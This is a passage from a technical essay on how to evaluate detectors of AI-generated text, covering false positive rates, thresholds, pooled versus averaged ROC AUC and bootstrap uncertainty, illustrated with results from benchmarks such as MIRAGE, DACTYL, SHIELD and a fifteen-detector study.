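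| FPR | TPR, equal spread | TPR, human scores spread twice as widely | TPR, AI scores spread twice as widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 0.6% | 62% |
| 1% | 50% | 16% | 75% |
| 5% | 75% | 65% | 85% |
| 20% | 93% | 98% | 92% |

The detector in the third column is the best of the three at an FPR of 20% and by far the worst at 1%. This could happen if the benchmark mixes domains and the detector scores formal human prose much higher than casual human prose.

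### MIRAGE

Fu and colleagues report both kinds of measure for MIRAGE. Its human texts come from ten collections covering academic writing, email, websites, news and comments. They are 100 to 200 words long and date almost entirely from before 2021. Thirteen commercial and four open models polished a text, rewrote it or continued it from its first 30 tokens. Each request included one of 16 styles, chosen at random, such as "journalistic" or "poetic".

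MIRAGE has two halves. In the shared-input half, all 17 generators received the same 1,000 human texts for each task, which makes the generators easier to compare. In the disjoint-input half, each generator received its own 1,000, so this half contains far more human writing and is better for measuring false positives.

These are some results from the disjoint half, including those for DetectAnyLLM, the detector that Fu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. TPRs are at an FPR of 5%:

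| Detector | Generated, ROC AUC | Generated, TPR | Polished, ROC AUC | Polished, TPR | Rewritten, ROC AUC | Rewritten, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.64 | 2.8% | 0.55 | 3.6% | 0.51 | 2.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.78 | 43.1% | 0.57 | 11.9% | 0.55 | 10.3% |
| ImBD | 0.86 | 40.7% | 0.79 | 27.3% | 0.78 | 29.3% |
| DetectAnyLLM | 0.95 | 77.7% | 0.93 | 77.6% | 0.92 | 77.8% |

On generated text, ImBD has a much higher ROC AUC than Fast-DetectGPT but catches slightly fewer AI texts at an FPR of 5%. Fast-DetectGPT's lead at that FPR nearly disappears in the shared half (42.0% to 41.8%), and ImBD is ahead on both measures on GPT-4o's texts alone, so the lead doesn't make Fast-DetectGPT the better detector. But the results suggest that ImBD's advantage on generated text is mostly at FPRs too high for a school to accept. On polished and rewritten text, ImBD leads on both measures.

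DetectGPT is a more extreme case. Its ROC AUC of 0.64 on generated text is better than guessing, but at an FPR of 5% it catches only 2.8% of the AI texts, fewer than the 5% expected from flagging texts at random.

Fu and colleagues describe the gain from ImBD to DetectAnyLLM on generated text as an improvement of 66%, although the ROC AUC rose only from 0.86 to 0.95. Their formula is

$$\frac{\text{new}-\text{old}}{1-\text{old}}=\frac{0.9525-0.8597}{1-0.8597}=0.66$$

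This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the new detector covers. It describes progress near the top of a scale reasonably well, but it gives 50% both for a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 and for a rise from 0.50 to 0.75. The paper always uses ImBD as the "old" detector, even for the TPR on generated text, where Fast-DetectGPT was better. Readers should compare the original scores, which the paper prints in full.

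### An oddity in MIRAGE's shared-input results

MIRAGE's tables also include the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's labels. Unlike the TPR and FPR, it depends on the mix of texts. If $\pi$ is the share of AI texts in the test and $q$ is the share of all texts that the detector flags, then

$$\text{MCC}=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

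The disjoint half has one AI text for each human text. The shared half has about 16, because a few of the 17 AI versions failed a length check. A detector with similar error rates on both halves should therefore have a much lower MCC on the shared half. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of human texts correctly labelled, should stay about the same. These are the results for generated text:

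| Detector | Balanced accuracy, disjoint | Balanced accuracy, shared | MCC, disjoint | MCC, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| ImBD | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| DetectAnyLLM | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Fast-DetectGPT's MCC falls almost exactly as the formula predicts. If ImBD and DetectAnyLLM had the same error rates as in the disjoint half, their MCCs should have fallen to about 0.3 and 0.52. Instead, their MCCs are what balanced data would produce, as they also are for polished and rewritten text. A very low threshold could also produce these values, but ImBD would then have to flag about 42% of the human texts.

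The paper's supplement gives shared-input results for GPT-4o alone, with one AI text per human text, and every detector's MCC there fits balanced data. A possible explanation is that Fu and colleagues averaged single-generator results for the two best detectors but pooled all the texts for the others. This is a guess, and they repeat the figures on their project page without explaining them. Until someone confirms the cause, the MCCs of these two detectors can't be reliably compared with the rest. The ROC AUC, balanced accuracy and TPR don't depend on the mix of texts, and DetectAnyLLM leads on all three.

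### How many human texts a low rate requires

Measuring a low FPR requires a large sample of human text. A detector with a true FPR of 1% has a 4.9% chance of flagging none of 300 independent human texts, since $0.99^{300}=0.049$. With a true FPR of 0.5%, the chance is 22%. Finding no false positives in 300 texts is therefore easily compatible with an FPR of 0.5%, and still barely compatible with 1%.

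With no false positives in $n$ texts, the upper 95% confidence limit is about $3/n$. The limit is higher if the detector makes even one mistake. This table gives the approximate number of human texts needed to rule out a given FPR with 95% confidence:

| FPR to rule out | With no false positives | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

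The numbers hold only if the texts are independent. Essays by the same student share that student's writing habits, so 3,000 essays by 300 students provide less evidence than 3,000 essays by 3,000 students.

Measuring TPR at 1% FPR also requires more than 300 human texts, because the highest-scoring human texts determine the threshold. The detector with equal spread from the first example has a true TPR of 50% at 1% FPR. If the builder sets the threshold at the third-highest of 300 human scores, the threshold's true FPR will usually lie between 0.2% and 2.4%, so the measured TPR could be anywhere from 29% to 64%, even with unlimited AI texts. With 3,000 human texts and the threshold at the 30th-highest score, the TPR range narrows to between 44% and 55%. For comparison, 300 human and 300 AI texts are enough to place the same detector's ROC AUC between 0.93 and 0.97.

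The number of AI texts matters less than the number of human texts. With 500 AI texts, the standard error of a TPR near 50% is about two percentage points. A builder who has 500 human texts and ten AI versions of each would therefore gain more from adding human texts than from running another generator. Human texts are also easy to collect if a suitable archive exists.

### From error rates to flagged essays

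A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs to know the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of essays that are AI text, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI text. At an FPR of 1%, the equal-spread detector flags 50 of them and nine of the 900 human essays, so 50 of 59 flags, or 85%, are correct. The table gives the same calculation for all three detectors with a ROC AUC of 0.95:

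| FPR | Correct flags, equal spread | Correct flags, human scores spread twice as widely | Correct flags, AI scores spread twice as widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 41% | 99% |
| 1% | 85% | 65% | 89% |
| 5% | 63% | 59% | 65% |

At an FPR of 5%, at least a third of the flags fall on students who wrote their own essays. If DetectAnyLLM performed as it did on MIRAGE's generated text, it would flag 78 AI essays and 45 human ones, so 63% of its flags would be correct.

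A stricter threshold usually makes flags more reliable, but the middle detector is an exception. Lowering its FPR from 1% to 0.1% reduces the share of correct flags from 65% to 41%, because the TPR falls by a larger factor than the FPR. A school that knew only the FPR would think it had made the detector safer. It would falsely accuse fewer students, but each accusation would be more likely to be false.

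The result also depends on the share of essays that are AI text, which a school can only estimate. If that share were 2% instead of 10%, only about half of the equal-spread detector's flags at an FPR of 1% would be correct. A benchmark can include the calculation for 2%, 10% and 30% so that readers can use the one closest to their own estimate.

### Setting a threshold on separate texts

A builder should choose the threshold on a separate calibration set of human texts, fix it, and then measure both the FPR and the TPR on the test set. If the builder chooses the threshold on the test set so that 1% of its human texts score above it, the test FPR will be 1% by construction, which is not evidence that the detector will falsely flag 1% of new texts.

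For example, a builder could score 999 human essays and put the threshold just above the tenth-highest score. A new essay of the same kind is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of scoring above the tenth-highest. But the 1% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the true FPR of any one such threshold will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. A builder who needs to be 95% confident that it is below 1% can put the threshold just above the fifth-highest score, but the detector will then catch fewer AI texts.

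Some detectors come with this kind of control built in. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) presents a statistical classifier with controlled error rates. Guarantees of this sort normally assume that new texts resemble the calibration texts. A threshold set on news carries no such promise for reviews, so the next step is to apply it unchanged to other domains. Here is an invented example for one detector:

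| Test texts | FPR and TPR, threshold refitted on each domain | FPR and TPR, threshold fixed on separate news texts |
|---|---|---|
| News | 1.0%, 82% | 1.1%, 83% |
| Reviews | 1.0%, 41% | 8.0%, 70% |
| Abstracts | 1.0%, 78% | 0.1%, 52% |

With the fixed threshold, the detector falsely flags eight times as many reviews as intended and misses nearly half the AI abstracts. These results show what happens when someone uses the detector on a new kind of text without adjusting it. The refitted results are also useful because they show how well the detector could do if the user had human texts from each domain to set a threshold.

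The calibration set needs only human texts, so the threshold doesn't have to change whenever a new language model appears. Those texts need the same length range, mix of authors and cleaning steps as the texts people will run the detector on.

### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas use the term "policy cap" for the highest FPR that a user will accept. For each detector, they looked for the threshold that met the cap, and then they compared how many AI texts the detectors missed.

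Their 1,992 human passages date from before 2020 and include 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four generators, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a matching set of 1,992. The table gives the lowest and highest share of AI texts that each detector missed across the four generators:

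| Cap on FPR | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.95–2.1% | 7.5–51.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.35% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% |

Pangram did best at every cap. GPTZero looks useless at 0.5% and excellent at 1% because its scores are coarse. It gave about 14 human passages the same top scores as nearly all the AI texts, so its FPR could be zero or 0.71% but nothing in between, and a cap of 0.5% forced it to flag nothing. Someone who saw only the 0.5% results would rank Originality.ai above GPTZero, but at 1% GPTZero missed fewer texts than Originality.ai for three of the four generators.

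The sample of 1,992 passages is too small to test the strictest cap, a false positive rate of 0.01%, which would allow only 0.2 false positives. Pangram and Originality.ai each made one, which is a rate of 0.05%, or five times the cap. Even a detector that made no false positives on this sample could have a true rate of up to 0.15%.

Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same passages they used to compare the detectors. Their statement that Pangram "realizes exactly 0.01 FPR" at a cap of 1% therefore confirms only that the threshold search worked. Their results also give a reason to doubt that one threshold would suit every genre. When they instead chose the threshold with the largest difference between TPR and FPR, Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels.

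Pooling the genres can also hide a high false positive rate in one of them. A cap of 0.5% allows ten false positives in the whole collection. If all ten fell on the 100 restaurant reviews, the detector would falsely flag one review in ten and still meet the cap. A builder should check the cap in each domain separately, which again requires more human texts. A policy cap is still a good idea, and Pangram's lead at 0.5% is large enough that new thresholds probably wouldn't erase it.

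### DACTYL's simulated essay deployment

*DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) tested how detectors perform on unfamiliar essays. The benchmark covers tweets, reviews, abstracts, news, student essays and creative writing. Eleven language models wrote its main AI texts, usually after seeing one or more human examples. A separate section tests resistance to evasion.

Thorat and Caines trained several classifiers on these texts with two methods. The usual one, binary cross-entropy, penalises a classifier when its predicted score for a text is far from the true label. The other directly optimises a version of partial AUC that also leaves out the part of the ROC curve with a low TPR. On DACTYL's own student essays, the best classifier trained with binary cross-entropy did marginally better.

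They then simulated deployment with essays from two other collections. The 3,958 human essays included work by students learning English at a South Korean university. The 5,120 AI essays came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, and many of them had undergone changes designed to make detection harder. These were the results at the lowest FPR reported for each kind of training:

| Training | FPR | TPR | Correct flags if 10% of essays are AI text |
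|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 91.41% | 85.72% | 9% |
| Partial AUC | 0.66% | 84.16% | 93% |

The first classifier flagged human essays more often than AI essays, so a school would have done better by flagging essays at random. The two classifiers had performed almost the same on familiar essays. Any classifier can reach an FPR of zero with a high enough threshold, so an FPR of 91.41% can be the "lowest" only among a limited set of thresholds. The failure may therefore be due partly to the threshold and partly to how the classifier ranked the essays.

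Other results show that the ranking differed too. Thorat and Caines measured the area under the ROC curve within the region where the FPR is at most 30% and the TPR is at least 40%, scaled so that 100 is perfect. On the new essays, the largest model, DeBERTa, scored 59.6 with cross-entropy training and 88.9 with partial AUC training.

The better training method didn't work well on every dataset. On AuTexTification, an older collection of reviews and news, the same measure was 0.9 for DeBERTa with partial AUC training and zero with cross-entropy, even though DACTYL's training data included both domains. The success on essays is good evidence that FPR can stay low when the source changes, but one result doesn't establish that it usually will.

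DACTYL also reports both ROC AUC and partial AUC for existing detectors. Averaged over its six domains, Binoculars had a higher ROC AUC than Desklib (0.93 versus 0.91), but Desklib did better at FPRs below 5%. The published partial AUCs convert to an average TPR in that range of 76% for Desklib and 67% for Binoculars. On tweets and reviews, Binoculars caught fewer than half of the AI texts at every FPR below 5%.

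### SHIELD

Measuring detection at a fixed FPR requires choosing which FPR to use. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) instead uses the whole ROC curve and gives more weight to lower FPRs. Its benchmark, SHIELD, has 87,500 human texts from before 2021, in seven writing styles, and 612,500 versions rephrased by seven open models. SHIELD also includes altered texts that test resistance to evasion, but the results below exclude them.

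The weighted ROC AUC is an average of the TPR over all FPRs, in which an FPR of $t$ has a weight proportional to

$$e^{-kt},\quad k=20\ln 2$$

The weight halves with every five-percentage-point increase in FPR, so half of the total falls below an FPR of 5% and three quarters below 10%, but only 13% falls below 1%. For a school that limits FPR to 1%, most of the score still reflects thresholds it would never use.

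The second part of SHIELD's method is a stability score. In each condition, such as one writing style, Ayoobi and colleagues found the threshold with the largest difference between TPR and FPR, and recorded the FPR there. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these FPRs across conditions, the stability score is $2^{-10\sigma}$. It is 1 if the FPR is the same everywhere and 0.5 if the standard deviation is ten percentage points. The final score is the average weighted ROC AUC multiplied by the stability score.

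These are the results for text rephrased by Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, across all writing styles:

| Detector | ROC AUC | Weighted ROC AUC | Stability | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.552 | 0.409 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.946 | 0.803 | 0.605 | 0.486 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.822 | 0.361 | 0.418 | 0.151 |
| RADAR | 0.798 | 0.423 | 0.148 | 0.063 |

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT have nearly equal ROC AUC, but Fast-DetectGPT detects more AI texts at low FPRs. RADAR does better than plain log-likelihood at low FPRs, but its final score is less than half of log-likelihood's. RADAR's stability of 0.148 means the standard deviation of its FPR across conditions was about 28 percentage points.

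The stability score is meant to reflect real use, in which a detector has one threshold for all texts. But it uses a new threshold for each condition, so it can miss the errors that a single threshold would cause. Suppose a detector's scores all have a standard deviation of 1. On news, human texts average 0 and AI texts average 3. On reviews, the averages are 3 and 6. The best thresholds are 1.5 and 4.5, both with an FPR of 6.7%, so the detector gets a perfect stability score of 1. With the news threshold, however, it would flag 93% of human reviews.

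A more direct test would fix the threshold on one set of human texts and report the FPR on each of the others, as in the invented example of news, reviews and abstracts. SHIELD has 87,500 human texts, more than enough for this. SHIELD's weighted ROC AUC is also useful to readers who haven't settled on an FPR, though they need to see it separately from the stability score.

### Which figure should lead

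TPR at a fixed FPR should be the main result if readers will act on individual flags. A university choosing a detector for misconduct cases can use "82% of AI essays caught at an FPR of 1%" directly, and it can work out how many flags would be wrong. It can't do either with a ROC AUC of 0.97. The builder should choose the FPR before testing, as with the cut-off for partial AUC. Publishing the TPR at several FPRs, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, serves readers with different tolerances for false positives and makes it easier to notice if the builder chose an FPR that makes the results look better.

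ROC AUC should be the main metric for comparing cells, such as rewriting and polishing, because each cell often has only a few hundred human texts, too few to set a stable threshold at a low FPR. It also suits early development, because it shows whether a weak detector is improving even when its TPR at 1% FPR stays near zero.

A practical rule is to report a TPR at a fixed FPR only if at least about 30 human texts score above the threshold. That means 600 human texts for an FPR of 5% (the rate RAID uses), 3,000 for 1% and 30,000 for 0.1%. The minimum of 30 is a judgement, but with only three texts above the threshold, the TPR in the earlier example could be wrong by 20 points.

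To follow this rule, the university with 3,600 older coursework texts could use one of its three collections to set the threshold for a 1% FPR and the other two to test it. Only about 12 of the 1,200 calibration texts would score above that threshold, so the university should either collect more texts or set the threshold for a 2.5% FPR. Its main table would give the FPR and TPR at the fixed threshold, measured on the remaining 2,400 human texts and their AI versions. A second table would give the ROC AUC for each genre and revision type, so the university could next examine the kinds of text with low values.

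## Combining results across domains, revision types and models

A benchmark with five domains, five generators and four tasks (generating, polishing, rewriting and expanding) has 100 cells, each with its own ROC AUC. The results fit conveniently in one table per generator, with domains as rows and tasks as columns. The cells in a row share the same human texts, so at a fixed threshold each row has one FPR but a separate TPR for each task.

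A single score for the whole grid hides where a detector fails. For example, it would not show that ImBD did worse on rewritten news than on generated news. Averages by row and by column can hide failures too. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with five domains, tested detectors on fully generated text and on three kinds of human–AI collaboration. For zero-shot detectors, the domains kept about the same order of difficulty in all four settings. For trained detectors, the weakest domain changed between settings, so a reader would need the individual cells to find it.

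### Averaged and pooled ROC AUC

There are two common ways to get one ROC AUC from several domains. The builder can calculate it in each domain and average the results, or pool all the texts and calculate it once. Take two domains with these detector scores:

| Domain | Human scores | AI scores | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1.0 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | 1.0 |

The average is 1.0. Pooling gives four AI and four human texts, which make 16 pairs:

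| AI text from | Human text from | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4 | 4 |
| B | B | 4 | 4 |
| B | A | 4 | 4 |
| A | B | 4 | 0 |

The detector ranks texts perfectly within each domain, but it scores every text in domain B higher than every text in domain A. As a result, only 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, and the pooled ROC AUC is 0.75.

Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give the general formula:

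$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\text{AUC}_{ij}$$

Here $\text{AUC}_{ij}$ compares the AI texts of domain $i$ with the human texts of domain $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of all pairs that these make up. With ten domains of equal size, 90% of the pairs compare texts from different domains. If the domains are stacked like A and B, half of those pairs are in the wrong order and the pooled AUC is 0.55.

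Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose domain C is 90% AI text, domain D is 10% AI text, and both have the same number of texts. A program that scores every text in C as 1 and every text in D as 0 has a ROC AUC of 0.5 in each domain, because all the scores within a domain are tied. Its ROC AUC on the pooled texts is 0.90. A builder who pools texts should keep the share of AI text the same in every domain to avoid rewarding detectors for recognising the domain.

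The averaged value measures how well a detector ranks texts of one kind. It suits a journal that receives only abstracts, or a user who can set a separate threshold for each domain. The pooled value measures how well the detector ranks texts of different kinds together. It suits a website that screens everything with one threshold, but only if the website's mix of texts matches the benchmark's.

The mix of domains can also change which detector ranks higher. Suppose one detector behaves as in the example with A and B, and a second has a ROC AUC of 0.85 both within each domain and across them. The second detector is worse in both domains, but with equal numbers of texts from A and B, it has the higher pooled value, 0.85 to 0.75. If 90% of the texts come from A, the first detector has the higher pooled value, 0.91 to 0.85.

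Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, found such reversals in real data from a related problem. They compared 35 methods of estimating whether a language model's answer is wrong, using four sets of questions. In 239 comparisons, one method had the higher ROC AUC on all four sets, but in 66 of these the other method had the higher ROC AUC on some mix of the sets. Adjusting each method's scores to have a similar distribution on every set removed all 66 reversals. The same mechanism applies to detectors of AI text, though these counts don't show how common reversals are among them.

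A builder can report both the pooled value and the average across domains, and compare them. For Fast-DetectGPT, the pooled ROC AUC on the 32,000 texts collected by Zhao and colleagues was 0.600. *FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports values of 0.681, 0.673, 0.535 and 0.531 in the four domains, which average 0.605. The small gap suggests that pooling had little effect here, although neither summary shows that the detector was close to guessing in two domains.

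### One threshold, unequal false positive rates

In the example with domains A and B, a threshold of 3 catches every AI text, but its FPR is 0% in A and 100% in B. A threshold of 7 has an FPR of 0% in both domains, but it misses every AI text in A. No single threshold works well in both domains, which the averaged ROC AUC of 1.0 does not show.

Real detectors have milder versions of the problem. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set thresholds for an FPR of 1% on benchmark texts. On control web pages, an open Pangram model then had an FPR of 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones. The true rates may be lower, because the study counted any AI text among the control pages as a false positive. In Kirichenko's Russian tests, the FPR on genres left out of training was 31% for text written to attract search engines, 9% for prose and 6% for commercial text.

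A benchmark should list the false positive rate for each domain at one shared threshold, next to the averaged ROC AUC. If the rates differ widely, users who can't tell which domain a text comes from will have to accept the difference or choose another detector.

### Three ways to weight the cells

Suppose a university compares two detectors on essays and lab reports. It expects most of the AI texts it receives to be generated essays. These are invented ROC AUCs:

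| Cell | Expected share of AI texts | Detector P | Detector Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, generated | 60% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Essays, polished | 25% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Reports, generated | 10% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Reports, polished | 5% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| **Average with equal weights** | | **0.89** | **0.86** |
| **Average weighted by expected use** | | **0.91** | **0.94** |
| **Worst cell** | | **0.85** | **0.66** |

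P wins with equal weights and on its worst cell, but Q wins when the weights follow expected use.

Equal weights don't require guessing how people will use the detector, so they suit a public benchmark with many kinds of reader. But the result depends on how the builder divides the texts. If the university split essays into three genres with identical results, essays would supply six of the eight cells and Q would score higher, 0.90 to 0.89. RAID has a similar problem with generators because open models produced 71% of its AI texts.

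Weighting results by expected use makes them relevant to the university, but its estimate of the shares could be wrong. It can check how large an error would change its decision. If the split between generated and polished text within each genre stays the same, Q remains ahead until reports make up 38% of the AI texts. The university expects 15%, so its choice of Q doesn't depend on a precise estimate. Publishing every cell lets other readers do this calculation with their own shares.

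Reporting the worst cell reveals failures that both averages hide. Q is barely useful on polished reports, and an engineering department might receive little else. But choosing a detector by its worst cell alone bases the decision entirely on a cell with 5% of the AI texts. The worst cell is more useful as a warning reported next to an average. For example, *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) reports an average ROC AUC of 0.91 for its detector over four domains, along with the range from 0.85 on essays to 0.95 on scientific abstracts.

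False positive rates (FPRs) need their own weights because they are measured on human-written texts. The university should weight each genre's FPR by that genre's share of the human-written work it receives. Averaging FPRs over all the cells would count the same human texts again for every task and generator.

### Uncertainty when texts share a source

A benchmark can have thousands of AI texts but only a few hundred source texts. If an essay has an unusual style, all of its AI versions may be hard to detect. With $m$ versions of each source and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for two versions of the same source, the variance of a TPR is larger than for independent texts by a factor of

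$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of 2,000 AI texts, made up of ten versions of each of 200 essays, and $\rho$ is 0.3. The factor is 3.7, so the 2,000 texts give as much precision as about 540 independent ones. The standard error is 1.7 percentage points instead of 0.9.

The effect can be smaller in practice. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas in which groups of six comparisons shared the same background material, got intervals 11% to 27% wider when it resampled whole groups. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, which has three AI versions of each abstract, also got wider intervals by resampling papers, but its conclusions didn't change. A builder can't know the size of the effect beforehand, so it is safer to resample by source every time:

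1. Group each source text with all of its AI versions.
2. Within each domain, draw source texts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. With five sources, a draw might be 2, 5, 2, 1, 4.
3. Include every text that belongs to each source drawn. In this draw, the texts from source 2 count twice and those from source 3 drop out.
4. Recalculate every figure the benchmark will report, including the ROC AUC of each cell, the averages and the differences between detectors. Use the same draw for all detectors.
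5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times. For each figure, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recalculated values.

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) uses this method with 2,000 draws and notes that such intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of test texts but not from fitting a detector. They also treat the generators as fixed, so a narrow interval over five generators does not guarantee a similar result on a sixth.

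The group should be the largest unit whose texts resemble each other. If some students wrote several essays, the builder should resample students instead of essays. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions of this. A cluster bootstrap keeps all of each sampled person's texts, while a hierarchical bootstrap also resamples each person's texts and gives more cautious intervals. For web pages, the unit may be the site, since *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that false positives clustered by site, probably because of page templates.

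### The best and worst of a hundred cells

Even if a detector is equally good in every cell, some cells will look much better than others by chance. Suppose the true ROC AUC is 0.90 in each of 100 cells, and each cell has its own 50 human and 50 AI texts. Each estimated ROC AUC then has a standard error of about 0.03. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be near 0.8 and the highest near 0.97. A builder who reported only those two might present chance variation as a serious weakness and a great strength.

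The ordinary 95% interval for the worst cell is too narrow, because it assumes that the builder chose the cell before seeing the results. An interval that allows for 100 cells has to extend about 3.5 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. The bootstrap also shows how often each cell comes last. A cell that comes last in 90% of the draws is probably a real weakness, but if 20 different cells come last in different draws, the builder shouldn't single one out.

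The builder can also estimate how much of the spread between cells reflects real differences rather than sampling error. Suppose the 100 values have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives a variance of 0.0025. The standard error of 0.032 accounts for about 0.0010 of this variance, leaving 0.0015, or 59%, for real differences. If the worst cell has a ROC AUC of 0.78, a better estimate of its true value is 0.90 − 0.59 × 0.12 = 0.83. Testing that cell again on new texts would improve the estimate further.

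Strict guarantees over many comparisons need a lot of data. In a simulation by Movahhedrad and colleagues, one score's pooled ROC AUC was truly 0.04 higher than another's on an equal mix of three groups. Their method, which accounts for the choice of mix, confirmed the difference in 32 of 500 runs with 8,000 texts per group and in all 500 runs with 32,000.

### Fifteen detectors on seven test sets

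*Spotlights and Blindspots* (Stowe and Patil, 2026) shows how much conclusions about detectors depend on the test set and the metric. Stowe and Patil tested 15 variants of six public detection systems. Binoculars and RADAR had one variant each, Fast-DetectGPT had three with different scoring models, and Zippy, which measures how well a text compresses together with AI text, had two. The trained systems BiScope and DeTeCtive had four each, which differed in their training data.

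The seven test sets came from four collections. Three were from MAGE, two from an extended version of HC3, and one each from RAID and M4GT-Bench. Two of the seven contained texts that had been reworded without changing their meaning. The study also ran the detectors on three new collections of human writing: 1,630 short stories, 5,000 essays by students aged 11 to 17, and the combined posts of 5,000 Twitter users, which averaged only 26 words. These are the results for eight of the variants, with both rates at the default threshold:

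| Detector variant | Lowest ROC AUC | Highest ROC AUC | Mean ROC AUC | TPR, seven sets combined | Mean FPR, new human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 50% | 4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (Falcon) | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 63% | 15% |
| BiScope (creative writing) | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 41% | 0% |
| BiScope (essays) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 26% | 0% |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 83% | 41% |
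| Zippy (LZMA) | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 43% | 25% |
| RADAR | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 66% | 71% |
| DeTeCtive (TuringBench) | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 90% | 97% |

All 15 detector variants had a ROC AUC of 0.60 or less on at least one test set, and 14 reached at least 0.82 on another. A developer could therefore make almost any of these detectors look excellent or useless by choosing the test set. The mean is also of limited use for comparing detectors, since Binoculars and DeTeCtive (MAGE) both average 0.79 but behave very differently on human texts.

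For 11 of the 15 variants, the lowest ROC AUC came from one of the two sets of reworded texts, so the worst results for most variants would be higher without those sets. A drawback of worst-cell reporting is that adding one very hard set to a benchmark can lower every detector's result.

The ranking also changed with the metric. Stowe and Patil ranked the variants from 1 (best) to 15 on each test set and averaged the ranks:

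| Detector variant | Precision | TPR | F1 | ROC AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 2.6 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (Falcon) | 5.1 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| BiScope (essays) | 4.0 | 14.7 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE) | 7.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

The first three columns use a threshold of 0.5. DeTeCtive (MAGE) has the best average F1 rank of the 15 variants but is among the weaker ones on ROC AUC. It was trained on other texts from MAGE, which supplied three of the seven sets, and this may also have improved its F1 rank.

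F1 depends on the share of AI text. RAID's training set is an extreme case, since 97.1% of it is AI text and flagging everything would give an F1 of 98.5%. When Stowe and Patil varied the share in a sample from MAGE, the TPR at 1% FPR became erratic once human texts were scarce, while ROC AUC was steadier.

They also tried a threshold meant to equalize the FPR and the miss rate, which they chose on 1,000 texts from each collection and tested on the rest. With this threshold, Binoculars ranked first for TPR on all seven sets, but its average rank for precision fell to 11.7. Equal error rates should make a detector more balanced, so a mistake in choosing or applying the threshold may explain this result.

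On the new human texts, the detectors with low FPRs also missed many AI texts. Including seven further models that Stowe and Patil trained themselves, no detector correctly labelled more than 80% of the new human texts while catching more than 80% of the AI texts in the original sets. Averages again hid large differences between domains. Zippy (LZMA) falsely flagged 66% of the student essays but only 5% of the stories and 4% of the Twitter posts. (The paper's discussion names the Twitter posts as Zippy's weak point, but its table of results shows that it was the essays.)

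Part of this trade-off comes from the thresholds. BiScope (essays) caught only 26% of the AI texts despite an average ROC AUC of 0.76, so a lower threshold would catch more of them but add some false positives. The new collections contain no AI texts, so the study doesn't measure how well any detector would rank human and AI texts within them. But default thresholds are unsafe on unfamiliar human writing. A school that used RADAR at its default threshold would have falsely flagged about a third of the student essays.

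### Measuring texts as well as detectors

Most summaries give every text in a cell the same weight, but some texts are more useful than others for ranking detectors. A text that every detector labels correctly, for example, doesn't help. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates both each student's ability and how informative each question is. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues applied it to detectors, treating texts as the questions and detectors as the students.

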